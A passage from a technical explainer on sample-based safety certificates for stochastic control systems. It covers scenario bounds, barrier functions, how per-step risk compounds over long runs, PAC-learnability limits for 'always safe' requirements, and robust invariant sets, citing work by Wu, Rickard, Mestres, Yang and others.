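The network for the eight-variable system has 211 weights. If the simple scenario formula applied to it, ε would be 44.5% instead of 1.9%. This system was by far the fastest to certify, although it has the most variables. Rickard and colleagues suggest that its starting states and failure set are easy to separate, whereas the trajectories of the first system move towards the failure set before turning away.

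Some trajectories of the third system fail. The method still produced a certificate for this system, whereas other methods either require a system that is always safe or apply only to random dynamics. To reach a loss of zero, however, the method had to remove so many trajectories that its bound on the failure probability was about 35 times the observed failure rate.

The direct test is therefore the better choice for an engineer who only wants to bound the failure probability, since it gave a lower ε in every case and took a few seconds. Rickard and colleagues want a certificate because they plan to use it to design controllers. To compute it, they approximate the conditions on the starting states and the failure set by checking them only at a finite number of points, which they assume are dense enough.

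### From most states to all states

Engineers can sometimes remove ε and conclude that a condition holds at every state. They need a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the condition can change between states, and they must require the condition to hold with some margin at the sampled states.

Suppose the state has n variables, each with a range of 3 metres. A finished barrier function satisfies its condition by some margin at each state, and this margin changes by at most 1 per metre the state moves. The engineers require a margin of at least 0.1 at every sampled state. If the condition failed at any point, the margin would be below 0.1 everywhere within 0.1 metres of it. Even in a corner of the state space, this region covers a thirtieth of each variable's range, so it fills at least (1/30)ⁿ of the volume. A clean test with ε = (1/30)ⁿ therefore rules out, with confidence 1 − δ,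 any failure of the condition.

The required number of samples is proportional to 1/ε. Each additional variable divides ε by 30, so it multiplies the number of samples by 30. With a δ of 10⁻⁶, the test needs about 400 samples for one variable, 12,400 for two and 7 × 10¹⁸ for twelve.

In *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) apply this reasoning to systems with random disturbances, using a scenario program that also chooses the barrier function. They compare the available margin, given by the program's optimum, with the margin that L requires. The number of samples they need also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

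Rickard and colleagues compared their method with a Lipschitz method of the same type on a two-variable model of an electric motor. The Lipschitz method needed 257,149 samples to certify safety for all starting states with 99% confidence. Their own method bounded the risk at 1% with the same confidence from 1,000 samples, although each sample is a whole trajectory rather than a single step. For a four-variable system, the Lipschitz method could guarantee a confidence of only 10⁻³⁰, which is useless, while their own method bounded the risk at 2.0%, again from 1,000 trajectories.

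Salamati and Zamani tried to reduce the number of samples by combining the Lipschitz argument with wait-and-judge. They solve the program for a chosen number of samples and only then check whether the margin is large enough. In their example, two water tanks should stay out of a critical zone for five steps with at least 90% probability. An attempt with 500 sampled states was inconclusive. They report that 70,000 were enough for 99% confidence, compared with 1,337,297 for the method of Salamati and colleagues.

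This saving disappears when the calculation is corrected. For 10 determining samples out of 70,000, Salamati and Zamani give an ε of about 0.00007, which is less than 10/70,000. The solution of their equation is about 0.00036, which makes the margin too small, and they would need about 270,000 samples. The earlier method had fixed its required margin at 0.04, but the program achieved 0.1025. With a required margin of 0.1025, the earlier method would have needed only about 204,000 samples, so wait-and-judge saved nothing here.

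Both calculations also leave out the size of the state space, in which each water level has a range of 9 metres. The general formula of Salamati and colleagues includes this size, which makes all these sample sizes about 100 times larger.

The Lipschitz constant must also be right. Rickard and colleagues had to estimate the constants that the Lipschitz method requires for their four-variable system. An estimate from samples can miss a small region where the system changes abruptly. If the true constant is larger than the estimate, the margin is too small, and the condition can fail between the sampled states even though it holds at all of them.

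## How does a per-step bound add up over a long run?

A car with a 99.9% chance of staying in its lane at every step may still be more likely than not to leave it within 1,000 steps. How fast the risk grows depends on whether the one-step bound holds at every state and on what else engineers know about the steps.

### Multiplying the steps

Let Z be a set inside the safe set. Suppose that from every state in Z, the next disturbance pushes the system out of Z with probability at most q, and that the disturbances are independent. Take a run that has stayed in Z for t steps. Wherever in Z it is now, it stays for one more step with probability at least 1 − q, because the next disturbance doesn't depend on the earlier ones. Therefore

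P( in Z up to step t + 1 ) ≥ (1 − q) × P( in Z up to step t )

Applying this H times, from any start in Z, gives

P( in Z for H steps ) ≥ (1 − q)ᴴ

The probability of leaving is then at most 1 − (1 − q)ᴴ, which is never more than Hq.

If a system leaves the safe set with probability at most q = 0.001 at each step, the probability that it stays inside for H = 1,000 steps is only guaranteed to be at least (1 − q)^H, or about 36.8%. The simpler upper bound on the probability of failure, Hq, is 1, which is uninformative. Without more information, the 36.8% bound can't be improved, because a system that leaves with probability exactly q from every safe state stays inside with exactly that probability.

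To keep the probability of failure below ε, engineers need

q ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/H)

To keep the probability of failure over 1,000 steps to at most 1%, the per-step bound q can be at most 1.005 × 10⁻⁵. If the controller acts ten times per second, 1,000 steps last only 100 seconds. An hour-long run has 36,000 steps, so the same 1% limit requires a q of at most about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷.

The proof allows the risk to vary from state to state, as long as it never exceeds q. But the proof fails if one large gust makes another more likely, unless the state includes the variables that link the gusts, such as the current wind speed.

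### Whole trips or single steps

Engineers can certify the 1% limit over 1,000 steps by testing whole trips or single steps. With a δ of 10⁻⁶ and no observed failures, they need 1,375 trips, or 1.375 million steps, if they test whole trips, and 1,374,632 draws if they test single steps. The totals are almost the same because (1 − q)ᴴ equals 1 − ε, so a system at the limit passes N trips with the same probability as NH separate steps.

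The two tests support different claims, however.

| | 1,375 whole trips | 1.375 million single steps |
|---|---|---|
| One test draws | A start and 1,000 disturbances | One disturbance |
| Claim | At most 1% of trips fail, for starts drawn as in the test | At most 1% of trips fail, from every start in Z |
| Trips of 10,000 steps | No claim | At most 9.6% fail |
| Disturbances that depend on each other within a trip | Allowed | Not allowed |

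The single-step claim holds only if every draw tests the same event and that event covers every state. For the car that halves its offset, "the gust exceeds half a metre" is such an event, because a smaller gust is harmless everywhere between −1 and 1. If engineers instead test each step from a random state, they bound only the average risk. The system may then drift towards high-risk states, as the cars did under the faulty controller that halved their distance from the kerb.

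### Checking each disturbance against every state

Wu and colleagues use an event of this kind for the state-uniform guarantee in their finite-time paper, where f is known. Their barrier function h is positive on the certified set and at most zero outside the safe set. For each sampled disturbance d, they require

h(f(x, d)) ≥ 0.99 h(x) for every x in the safe set

When f and h are polynomials, a solver can prove such an inequality for all states at once by rewriting it in terms of sums of squares, which can't be negative. Whether a disturbance passes this test therefore doesn't depend on the current state, so the one-step bounds can be multiplied. With confidence at least 1 − δ, if the certified set is not empty, the system stays in it for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ from every starting state in the set, and the confidence doesn't decrease as k grows.

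In their first example, the safe set is a disc, the system has two variables, and h has degree 4. The table shows the results at 99.9% confidence. The last two columns show the theorem applied to 5 and 100 steps.

| ε | Certified share of the safe set | Computing time | Safe for 5 steps | Safe for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85.8% | 3.5 s | 3.1% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 73.9% | 5.3 s | 32.8% | 0% |
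| 0.1 | 69.1% | 9.6 s | 59.0% | 0.003% |
| 0.05 | 66.5% | 28.6 s | 77.4% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 64.5% | 463 s | 95.1% | 36.6% |

A worst-case method given the full range of disturbances found no set with polynomials of degree 4 or 6. With degree 8 it certified 45.4% of the disc, compared with 70.3% for the sampled method at ε = 0.2. But the worst-case set is safe forever, while the sampled method's guaranteed probability of staying safe falls to 33% after five steps. The sampled set is still larger at ε = 0.01, which is a fairer comparison.

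Long horizons require much more computation. Limiting the probability of failure to 1% over 1,000 steps would require about 4.4 million sampled disturbances for the 15 coefficients of a degree-4 polynomial. Each sample adds an inequality that the solver must prove over the whole safe set. With a per-step bound of ε = 0.01, there were about 4,400 of these inequalities, and they took most of eight minutes.

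In a predator–prey model, the worst-case method found no set at any of the degrees tried, while the sampled method with degree 6 and ε = 0.1 certified 72.7% of the safe set. With ε = 0.05, it guaranteed safety for three steps with a probability of 85.7%. But in a jet engine model, the sampled method also returned an empty set, for every ε up to 0.99. The method counts a disturbance as a violation if it breaks the condition at any state, even one the system rarely visits.

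### Reapplying a one-step certificate

If f is unknown, a solver can't check a disturbance against every state, so Wu and colleagues sample states and disturbances together in their one-step paper. For a system with two variables and a barrier function with four coefficients, they used 15,053 observed transitions and a δ of 10⁻⁶. They certified that at least 95% of the states in the safe set each have at least a 95% chance of staying safe for one step. The computation took 0.2 seconds.

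Wu and colleagues propose reapplying this guarantee at every step, but this bounds the risk of a whole run only if engineers know something about which states the system visits. The samples show that a random state followed by a random disturbance leads to a violation with probability at most 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. Even if the system's states stayed distributed like the samples, the bound on failure would grow by 0.25 percentage points per step and become useless after 400 steps, when it reaches 100%.

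The system itself was much safer than that. Wu and colleagues simulated a thousand successors for each of a million states, and none left the safe set. But 15,053 transitions are too few to establish a risk that low.

Wu and colleagues also tried drawing several disturbances for each state. With 1,000 states and one disturbance each, they could certify that 80% of states are at least 80% safe. With ten disturbances per state, they could certify that 80% of states are at least 96% safe. However, this takes ten times as many transitions, and by the formula for single disturbances, 10,000 transitions from different states would have raised the safety level to about 98%. Repeated draws from the same state are therefore useful mainly when starting states are hard to obtain, as they suggest.

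### Choosing a safe input at each step

A controller can also use the one-step condition to choose its inputs. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, define a function h that is zero or positive exactly on the safe set. At every safe state, some input must satisfy

P( h(next state) ≥ αh(x) ) ≥ 1 − q

where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. A safety filter takes the input that the ordinary controller proposes and changes it as little as possible to meet this condition. By the multiplication argument, the system then stays safe for H steps with probability at least (1 − q)ᴴ.

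Mestres and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot in a corridor one metre wide, with a per-step failure bound of q = 0.1 and a horizon of 20 steps. Over the full horizon, this guarantees only a 12% probability of safety. In 400 runs with each version of the filter, the robot left the corridor far less often than the 88% the bound allows. The researchers attribute the gap partly to limited knowledge of the disturbances and partly to treating each state separately rather than using information about the whole trajectory. To guarantee at most 1% failure over the same 20 steps, q would have to fall to about 0.0005. The version based on scenario programs would then need roughly 200 times as many samples.

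When the filter relies on samples, each one-step bound also has its own δ. Mestres and colleagues add the δs, so a δ of 1% per step gives 80% confidence over 20 steps. The sum is valid for 20 states fixed in advance, but the robot's later states depend on random disturbances and on a controller that uses the same samples. The proof therefore needs a state-uniform bound, but the definition provides only a pointwise one.

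In the corridor, the scenario version still has a uniform bound because the disturbance only shifts the robot sideways. If the smallest and largest sampled shifts satisfy the condition at a given position, so does every shift between them. With 113 samples, the chance that more than 10% of future shifts fall outside the sampled range is only 0.009%, so the bound holds for all 20 steps at once with 99.99% confidence.

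Mestres and colleagues also tested a filter on a real robot crossing a slanted, slippery ramp, using disturbances recorded over 5,000 steps. The robot stayed within the limits in four of five runs with the filter and consistently broke them without it. One failure in five runs shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate with the filter is below about 66%.

### Adding up an expected value

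Multiplication assumes the worst risk at every step, even if the system is almost never in the state where that risk applies. A barrier function whose average value rises slowly avoids this. Let B be zero or positive everywhere and at least ℓ on the failure set. From every safe state x, its expected value may rise by at most c in one step:

E[ B(next state) ] ≤ B(x) + c

Then, for a start at x₀,

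P( failure within H steps ) ≤ ( B(x₀) + cH ) / ℓ

To prove this, we freeze each run at the moment it fails. The expected value of B still rises by at most c per step, since a frozen run adds nothing, so after H steps it is at most B(x₀) + cH. B is at least ℓ on every failed run and is never negative, so its expected value is also at least ℓ times the probability of failure. Dividing by ℓ gives the bound. When c is zero, the expected value of B never rises, and B is called a supermartingale. Wu and colleagues take their version of the bound from Harold Kushner's 1967 book *Stochastic Stability and Control*.

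A car, like the toy car earlier, straightens itself but never steers back to the centre. At each step, a gust shifts it one centimetre to the left or right with equal probability. The lane ends 1.5 metres from the centre. A car at the right-hand edge of any set we choose inside the lane leaves that set with probability one half at the next step, so q is at least 0.5 and multiplication gives no useful bound.

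Now take B(y) = y², with y in metres. The expected value after a gust is

½(y + 0.01)² + ½(y − 0.01)² = y² + 0.0001

so c is 0.0001. On the failure set, B is at least 1.5² = 2.25. A car that starts in the centre therefore leaves the lane within 1,000 steps with probability at most 0.1/2.25 = 4.4%. If it starts half a metre from the centre, the bound is 15.6%.

The additive bound also gives Hq if we count leaving Z as failure and set B to 0 inside Z and 1 outside, because B's expected value then rises by at most q per step. A better choice of B helps when the risk is concentrated in states that the system seldom reaches. When the risk is similar everywhere, multiplying the per-step probabilities of staying in Z gives a tighter bound, especially over long runs. With q = 0.001 at every state, multiplication guarantees at least a 36.8% chance of staying in Z for 1,000 steps, whereas the additive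 bound guarantees 0%.

*Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) computes both B and the controller. It divides the safe set into cells and gives each cell one value of B and one control input. The expected value of B is then a sum over cells, and a linear program can minimise the largest starting value of B plus cH. The best B depends on the horizon, because a small c matters more than a low starting value over a long run. The method requires a known noise distribution.

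The same reasoning works if an opponent controls some of the uncertainty, provided c limits the largest expected rise the opponent can cause. Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan (2025), in *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions*, give the example of a water tank with uncertain rainfall and demand. To bound the probability that it runs dry within six months, they suggest treating the rainfall as random but assuming the highest possible demand every month.

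### Sampling errors add up too

When the distribution is unknown, engineers have to estimate the expected value of B from samples and add a margin for error. This margin becomes part of c, so it adds to the bound at every step.

In the first example of the finite-time paper, Wu and colleagues used a degree-8 polynomial and obtained a c of 0.0007 when they assumed a known distribution, and 0.0107 when they used sampled disturbances and a margin of 0.01. Over 100 steps, the contribution to the failure bound would be 7% with the known distribution and 107% with the sampled disturbances.

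The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the margin. With the constants from the earlier calculation, a margin of 0.01 required 527,000 samples. Keeping the margin's total contribution to 1% over 1,000 steps would require a margin of 0.00001 per step, which takes 527 billion samples.

Wu and colleagues claim a guarantee for only one step with this method, because the guarantee is pointwise. For the jet engine, where the other method found nothing, this method gave an average one-step safety bound of about 52%. They can extend it to several steps if the system follows a linear rule in each region and has additive noise, and B is also linear in each region. The estimation error then depends only on the average disturbance and is the same at every state within a region.

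### Using the size of the steps

The 4.4% bound for the drifting car is still far too high. The true probability is between three and four in a million, because most shifts to the left and right cancel out. A bound that uses the variance of each step can account for this.

Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a 2024 result by Cosner, Culbertson and Ames. Let h be zero or positive on the safe set, with an expected next value of at least κh(x), where κ is at most 1. Suppose that h never falls more than b below its expected value in one step, and that its variance per step is at most σ². Then

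P( exit within H steps ) ≤ ( v/(a + v) )^(a + v) × eᵃ

with a = κᴴh(x₀)/b and v = Hσ²/b².

For the drifting car and the right-hand edge, we can use h(y) = 1.5 − y. Its expected value doesn't change, so κ is 1. Both b and σ are 0.01. Over 1,000 steps, a is 150 and v is 1,000, which gives a bound of 0.0022%. Adding the same figure for the left-hand edge gives 0.0044%, a thousandth of the bound from y².

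This formula needs a hard limit b, which normally distributed disturbances don't have. Kaypak and colleagues limit the output of their barrier function, a neural network, to values between −1 and 1. This allows b = 2, but so large a b makes the bound nearly useless. Their new version lets engineers choose a smaller b and adds H times the probability that a single step exceeds it. For normally distributed disturbances, the extra term is at most

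H exp( −b²/(2σ²) )

In a simulation of a car driving in a circle between walls, using the true distribution of the disturbances, the older bound stayed close to 100% throughout the run. The new bound was close to zero with a horizon of 25 steps, but with horizons of 40 and 50 steps it rose whenever the car came near a wall. One reason is that the car's current margin is multiplied by κᴴ. With κ = 0.95, this factor is 28% over 25 steps and less than 8% over 50. Each step lasts a fiftieth of a second, so 50 steps cover only one second.

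Testing whole runs gave a much longer guarantee for the same task. Kaypak and colleagues trained five controllers and ran each for 200 episodes of 1,000 steps, with no violations. For any one controller, this shows with 95% confidence that at most 1.5% of episodes fail, if starting states are drawn as they were in the test. The formula covers a shorter time, but it can give a separate figure for the car's current state.

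## Can the guarantee hold for ever?

A system that leaves the safe set with the same positive probability at every step is certain to leave it eventually. At a risk of 0.001 per step, the chance of staying safe is 36.8% over 1,000 steps and 0.0045% over 10,000. For a guarantee to cover all time, the risk per step must fall to zero as the run continues, and sampling alone can't show that a risk is zero.

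The 1.37 million clean single-step tests from the earlier comparison with whole trips showed that at most about one disturbance in 100,000 is harmful. At ten steps per second, that bound guarantees only a 0.017% chance that the system lasts a day. A system with a true risk of 10⁻⁸ per step would pass the same tests 98.6% of the time but would still eventually fail.

### Requirements that no finite sample can settle

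Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved a theorem about this difficulty in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns a controller by trial and error. The system is a Markov decision process with finitely many states. In each state, the controller picks one of finitely many actions, which determines the probabilities of the next state. The algorithm can try actions, but it doesn't know these probabilities.

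The requirements are written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing infinite runs with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A requirement is finitary if some fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether a run meets it. For example, "avoid the failure set for 1,000 steps" is finitary, but "always avoid the failure set" isn't, because a run that has been safe for a million steps can still fail.

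Yang and colleagues call a requirement PAC-learnable if a single algorithm works in every such process. The algorithm must have probability at least 1 − δ of finding a controller whose chance of meeting the requirement is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may grow polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, but it can't depend on the unknown transition probabilities. They prove that a requirement is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary.

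Their simplest counterexample amounts to a robot at a junction with two possible actions. One leads to a shelter and the other to a pit, and the robot can't leave either place. Each action works only with a small probability p, and otherwise the robot stays at the junction. The robot must never fall into the pit. A controller that always picks the shelter action is certain to meet this requirement, and one that always picks the pit action is certain to fail eventually.

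Suppose that the algorithm tries N actions and the robot stays at the junction every time. This happens with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, and the algorithm can then only guess which action is which. For at least one of the two possible arrangements, it therefore gets the answer wrong with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. To keep this below δ, it needs

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

For a δ of 0.05, this means 2,302 attempts if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be as small as we like, no fixed number of attempts is enough.

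A finite horizon removes the problem because a danger that is hard to find is unlikely to cause a failure in that time. Suppose the robot only has to avoid the pit for 1,000 steps, and ε is 1%. If p is below 10⁻⁵, even the wrong action leads to the pit less than 1% of the time, so either action keeps the risk within ε. If p is larger, about 230,000 attempts are enough to choose correctly with 95% confidence.

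Yang and colleagues extend the result to every requirement that isn't finitary. They show that each such requirement has an infinite run whose verdict can be reversed by changing only what happens after a given step, however late that step is. They then use that run to build a pair of processes like the two junctions. For finitary requirements, they convert the task to maximizing total reward over a fixed number of steps, a problem for which PAC algorithms already existed.

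They also tested existing learning algorithms on the junction problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The smaller p was, the more samples the algorithms needed to find a near-optimal controller 90% of the time.

### Adding a fact about the system

The theorem rules out algorithms that work in every process without further information. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) shows that PAC learning is possible if the algorithm is also given the ε-recurrence time T.

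Under a fixed controller, a finite process eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and it keeps revisiting every state in the group. T is the number of steps a run needs to visit every state of such a group at least twice with probability at least 1 − ε, whichever fixed controller is in use. A run of T steps is therefore usually long enough to show the long-term behaviour, including any danger in it. At the junction, T is roughly the time the robot needs to reach the shelter or the pit. If p is one in a million and ε is 1%, T is about 4.6 million steps.

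The algorithm starts by assuming that any action it has rarely tried leads to success. It computes the best controller under this assumption, runs it for T steps and updates its estimates. This optimism drives exploration, because the controller tries untested actions that look attractive. The algorithm stops once it has tried every action often enough in the states that the controller could reach within T steps. The number of samples is polynomial in T and the other quantities.

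The polynomial can still be large. In one experiment, a robot on a small grid had to keep visiting two cells while avoiding a trap. The problem had 12 states, four actions and a T of 19. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula requires 71 million trials of an action in a given state before the algorithm may rely on its estimate. The resulting controller is guaranteed to be within 6ε, or 30 percentage points, of the best possible success rate. The computation took about 40 minutes, and every controller Perez and colleagues saw it return was optimal.

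Engineers who don't know T can bound it using the number of states and the smallest positive transition probability, but this bound can be extremely loose. On the grid, where the smallest probability is 0.2, the formula gives 22 billion steps instead of 19. Engineers also can't confirm the smallest probability from samples, since a transition that never appeared could be impossible or merely rare. Perez and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm, by Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu, that requires engineers to know which transitions are possible.

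### Weakening "for ever"

Engineers can instead change the requirement. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) considers objectives that give every infinite run a score. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. The paper proves that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable, under a definition that doesn't require the number of samples to be polynomial.

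"Never fail" doesn't satisfy this condition. It scores safe runs 1 and all others 0, so two runs that agree for a million steps can still have opposite scores.

Now suppose that the mission has a 0.1% chance of ending at each step, and that only failures before the end count. The mission has only a 1% chance of lasting more than 4,603 steps, so later events can change a run's score by at most 1%. This objective is uniformly continuous. Yang and colleagues prove the same for every formula in a version of temporal logic, proposed in 2017, in which "always" and "eventually" expire at random in this way. But the guarantee no longer covers all time, since the average mission in this example lasts 1,000 steps.

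Their general proof also doesn't provide a practical algorithm, because it treats every possible history of H steps as a separate state. With two states, two actions and a horizon of 4,603 steps, the number of histories has more than 2,700 digits.

Continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. Yang and colleagues describe an objective that assigns 0 to one infinite sequence and 1 to every other. The sequence is so irregular that no finite process produces it with positive probability. The objective isn't continuous, but it is trivial to learn because all controllers do equally well.

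### Why there must be a region without risk

Engineers who know the equations of motion and the full range of disturbances can sometimes prove without samples that a risk is exactly zero. A robust invariant set is a region where they can do this. For a large class of systems, no guarantee for all time is possible without such a set.

Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019), in *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, studied systems whose controller is still to be chosen. They define an infinite-horizon probabilistic controlled invariant set as one where, from every state in the set, some controller keeps the system there for ever with probability at least ε. Here ε is the probability of staying in the set, not the risk of leaving it.

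A single calculation isn't enough to find such a set, because a state may reach the required probability only by passing through states that fall short of it. For systems with finitely many states, Gao and colleagues therefore delete the states that fall short, recalculate the probabilities for the set that remains, and repeat until nothing changes. For continuous systems, they use the fact that, under their conditions, an infinite-horizon set always contains a robust controlled invariant set, in which suitable inputs keep the system with probability 1. They compute this inner set first, then work backwards to the states that can reach it with the required probability.

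In their paper on infinite-time guarantees, Wu and colleagues prove that a system with a fixed controller has a positive chance of staying safe for ever from some initial state if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set. They assume that f is continuous, that the safe set is compact, and that the disturbances are drawn independently from one distribution on a compact set D. This distribution must also have full support, meaning that disturbances near any point of D have a positive probability.

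One direction is immediate, because a system that starts in a robust invariant set stays there with probability 1. For the other direction, let V(x) be the probability that the system stays safe for ever from x, with V equal to zero outside the safe set. For every safe state,

V(x) = E[ V(f(x, d)) ]

because the chance of staying safe for ever is the average of the chances that remain after the next disturbance. Suppose that V is positive somewhere. The proof then has four steps:

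1. V reaches a largest value m at some safe state. When a sequence of states approaches a limit, V at the limit is at least as large as the limit of its values along the sequence. On a compact set, a function with this property always attains its maximum.
2. At a state where V equals m, the average of V over the next states is also m. No next state can have a higher value, so almost all of them must have the value m too.
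3. By repeating this argument, we find that the system stays among the states with value m for ever with probability 1. All these states are safe, so m must be 1.
4. Suppose that some disturbance in D could push the system out of this set. Because f is continuous and the set is closed, all sufficiently similar disturbances would push it out too. By full support, these have a positive probability, which contradicts step 3. So no disturbance in D can push the system out, and the set is robustly invariant.

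Wu and colleagues point out that the first three steps also follow from a 2014 result by Ilya Tkachev and Alessandro Abate. The fourth step links that result to sets that engineers can compute without knowing how the disturbances are distributed.

If one state has even a 1% chance of staying safe for ever, the theorem implies that another state has a 100% chance. The car that faces gusts of up to a metre has no robust invariant set in its lane, so it is certain to leave the lane eventually, however rare full gusts are. It is also certain to leave if the gusts are normally distributed and add to its offset, because such gusts have no upper limit.

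Compactness is essential. Without it, a system could climb a ladder with infinitely many rungs, one rung per time step, and fall with probability 1/4 on the first rung, 1/8 on the second, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1/2, so the system has at least an even chance of never falling, although every rung carries some risk. In a compact safe set with continuous dynamics, the rungs would have to accumulate near some limit state, and by step 1 that state would be safe for ever with probability 1.

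### Reaching the core

Wu and colleagues turn the theorem into a two-stage method. They first compute a robust invariant set, here called the core, and then use samples to bound the probability that the system reaches it safely.

In their first example, the safe set is a disc of radius 1, and each step multiplies the system's distance r from the centre by

|0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d|, with |d| ≤ 1

The worst disturbance is d = 1, which makes the factor 0.9 + r². This is at most 1 when r² ≤ 0.1, so the largest possible core is a smaller disc with 10% of the area. In most of the other examples, a solver finds the core by searching for a polynomial barrier function that meets its condition for every state and every disturbance in D.

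The second stage looks for another function h, which is zero or negative outside the safe set. For every sampled disturbance d and every safe state x outside the core, it must satisfy

h(f(x, d)) ≥ γ h(x), with γ > 1

The barrier functions in the finite-time method could shrink slightly at every step. Here h must grow wherever it is positive, so the system can't stay outside the core for long. Let h_max be an upper bound on h over the safe states outside the core, and let the certified set contain the states where h is at least some positive number h_min. (Wu and colleagues call these two numbers H and β.) While the condition holds and the system is still outside the core, h is at least γᵏh_min after k steps. It can't exceed h_max there, so the system must enter the core within

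K = ⌊ log_γ( h_max / h_min ) ⌋ + 1

steps, where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down.

If h is linear in its coefficients, scenario theory limits the risk per step to ε, as in the finite-time method. With confidence at least 1 − δ, the system therefore completes the K steps safely with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. Once it is in the core, there is no further risk, so for every start in the certified set

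P( safe for ever ) ≥ (1 − ε)ᴷ

For example, if γ is 1.1 and h_max is ten times h_min, the logarithm is 24.2, so K is 25. With an ε of 0.001, the system stays safe for ever with probability at least 0.999²⁵, or about 97.5%. If h starts at half of h_max, K is 8 and the bound rises to 99.2%. A single function h thus gives nested sets with different guarantees, and engineers can choose among them without solving the program again.

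A polynomial of degree 4 in two variables requires 45,816 sampled disturbances when ε and δ are both 0.001. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues draw a second dataset of the same size to fix some of the solver's auxiliary polynomials in advance. Otherwise, these polynomials' coefficients would count as further unknowns and increase the required sample size.

The second stage needs samples because a worst-case version can't certify any start outside the largest core. If h had to grow under every disturbance in D, every certified start would be sure to reach the core, so the certified starts and the core would together form a robust invariant set. In the disc example, the core is already the largest such set, so the worst-case version would certify no additional starts.

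### Results on nine systems

Wu and colleagues tested the method on nine systems with two to six variables, using ε = 0.03 and 99.9% confidence. The table shows the share of the safe set that each method certified in six of these systems, averaged over three sets of random samples. At this ε, the system must reach the core within 7 steps for an 80% guarantee and within 22 steps for a 50% guarantee.

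| System | Core | Worst-case version | Safe for ever with at least 80% probability | Safe for ever with at least 50% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc example | 10.0% | 10.0% | 42.8% | 74.2% |
| Predator–prey model | 66.9% | 78.6% | 88.9% | 92.2% |
| Nonlinear oscillator | 29.9% | 29.9% | 57.0% | 63.6% |
| Jet engine | 65.0% | 65.0% | 89.0% | 90.3% |
| Optical cavity, four variables | 64.4% | 64.8% | 97.2% | 98.8% |
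| Six-variable system | 6.5% | 6.5% | 19.1% | 72.5% |

The sampled method took between 73 seconds and 16 minutes on these systems, while the worst-case version took a few seconds at most.

The finite-time method certified regions of similar size, but its guarantee weakens with every step. In the disc example, a system that starts 0.45 from the centre stays safe for ever with probability at least 94.1%, because it needs at most two steps to reach the core. The finite-time guarantee for the same start falls below 94.1% at the third step and is under 5% after 100 steps.

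The new bounds are still very conservative. In the disc example, d has a standard deviation of only 0.07. Even at the edge of the disc, d would have to exceed 0.357 to push the system out in the next step, which has a probability of about one in ten million. Yet the method's guarantee for some starting points is 63% or less, because it allows for a failure probability of up to 3% at every step on the way to the core.

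A smaller ε would reduce this amount but would require more samples. To guarantee 99% over seven steps with a degree-4 polynomial, engineers would need about 32,000 samples instead of 1,528. When Wu and colleagues lowered ε from 0.15 to 0.03 in the disc example, the computing time rose from 21 seconds to three minutes and the largest certified set shrank.

More flexible functions also take longer to compute. At an ε of 0.15, polynomials of degree 8 certified larger regions than those of degree 4, but the computation took 17 minutes instead of 21 seconds. Degree 6 took two and a half minutes and gave almost the same result as degree 4.

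The core doesn't have to be the largest possible. For the predator–prey model, Wu and colleagues replaced a core that filled 65.6% of the safe set with one that filled 11.6%, and the largest certified region shrank only from 93.7% to 89.1%. However, a smaller core can take longer to reach, which weakens the guarantee.

They also checked the original predator–prey certificate by simulating 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps from each of 100,000 starting states. The share of safe runs was always above the certified bound. A simulation can't continue for ever, but the proof covers every step after a run reaches the core.

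### What engineers must know in advance

The method needs no Lipschitz constants and no formula for the distribution of the disturbances. Wu and colleagues tried four distributions with the same range in the predator–prey model. The core stayed the same, but the certified regions were generally larger when the disturbances were more concentrated around zero, a difference the method captured from samples alone.

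However, engineers must know f exactly and must also know D, the set of all possible disturbances. The learning algorithms in the theorem of Yang and colleagues lack this knowledge. A solver can use f and D to prove that certain moves are impossible, but an algorithm that only observes transitions can't tell an impossible move from a rare one.

The result can be very sensitive to D. In the disc example, if |d| could reach 1.2 instead of 1, the largest core would shrink from 10% of the disc to 1.7%. At 1.25, only the centre point would be left. The system would still be very safe if large disturbances stayed as rare as before, since it would almost always move towards the centre. But it would never reach the centre exactly, so the method could not certify any starting state except the centre itself.

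The samples help little in choosing between these limits. In this example, a disturbance of 1 is 14 standard deviations from the average, so 1,528 draws will practically never include one that large. Engineers therefore have to take the limit from other knowledge, such as the maximum force an actuator can produce.

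## When does the guarantee fail in use?

A certificate can be correct when engineers issue it but stop applying soon afterwards. The proof assumes that future runs come from the same distribution as the samples. That assumption can fail if the weather changes, a software update brings the system into new states, or an attacker chooses the rare inputs on which the controller fails.

### Changed conditions

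The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Let P be the reference distribution, Q the distribution in use, and τ the distance between them. Since failure is an event,

Q(failure) ≤ P(failure) + τ ≤ ε + τ

We can't improve this bound without more information, because the new conditions may replace a share τ of safe cases with failing ones and change nothing else.

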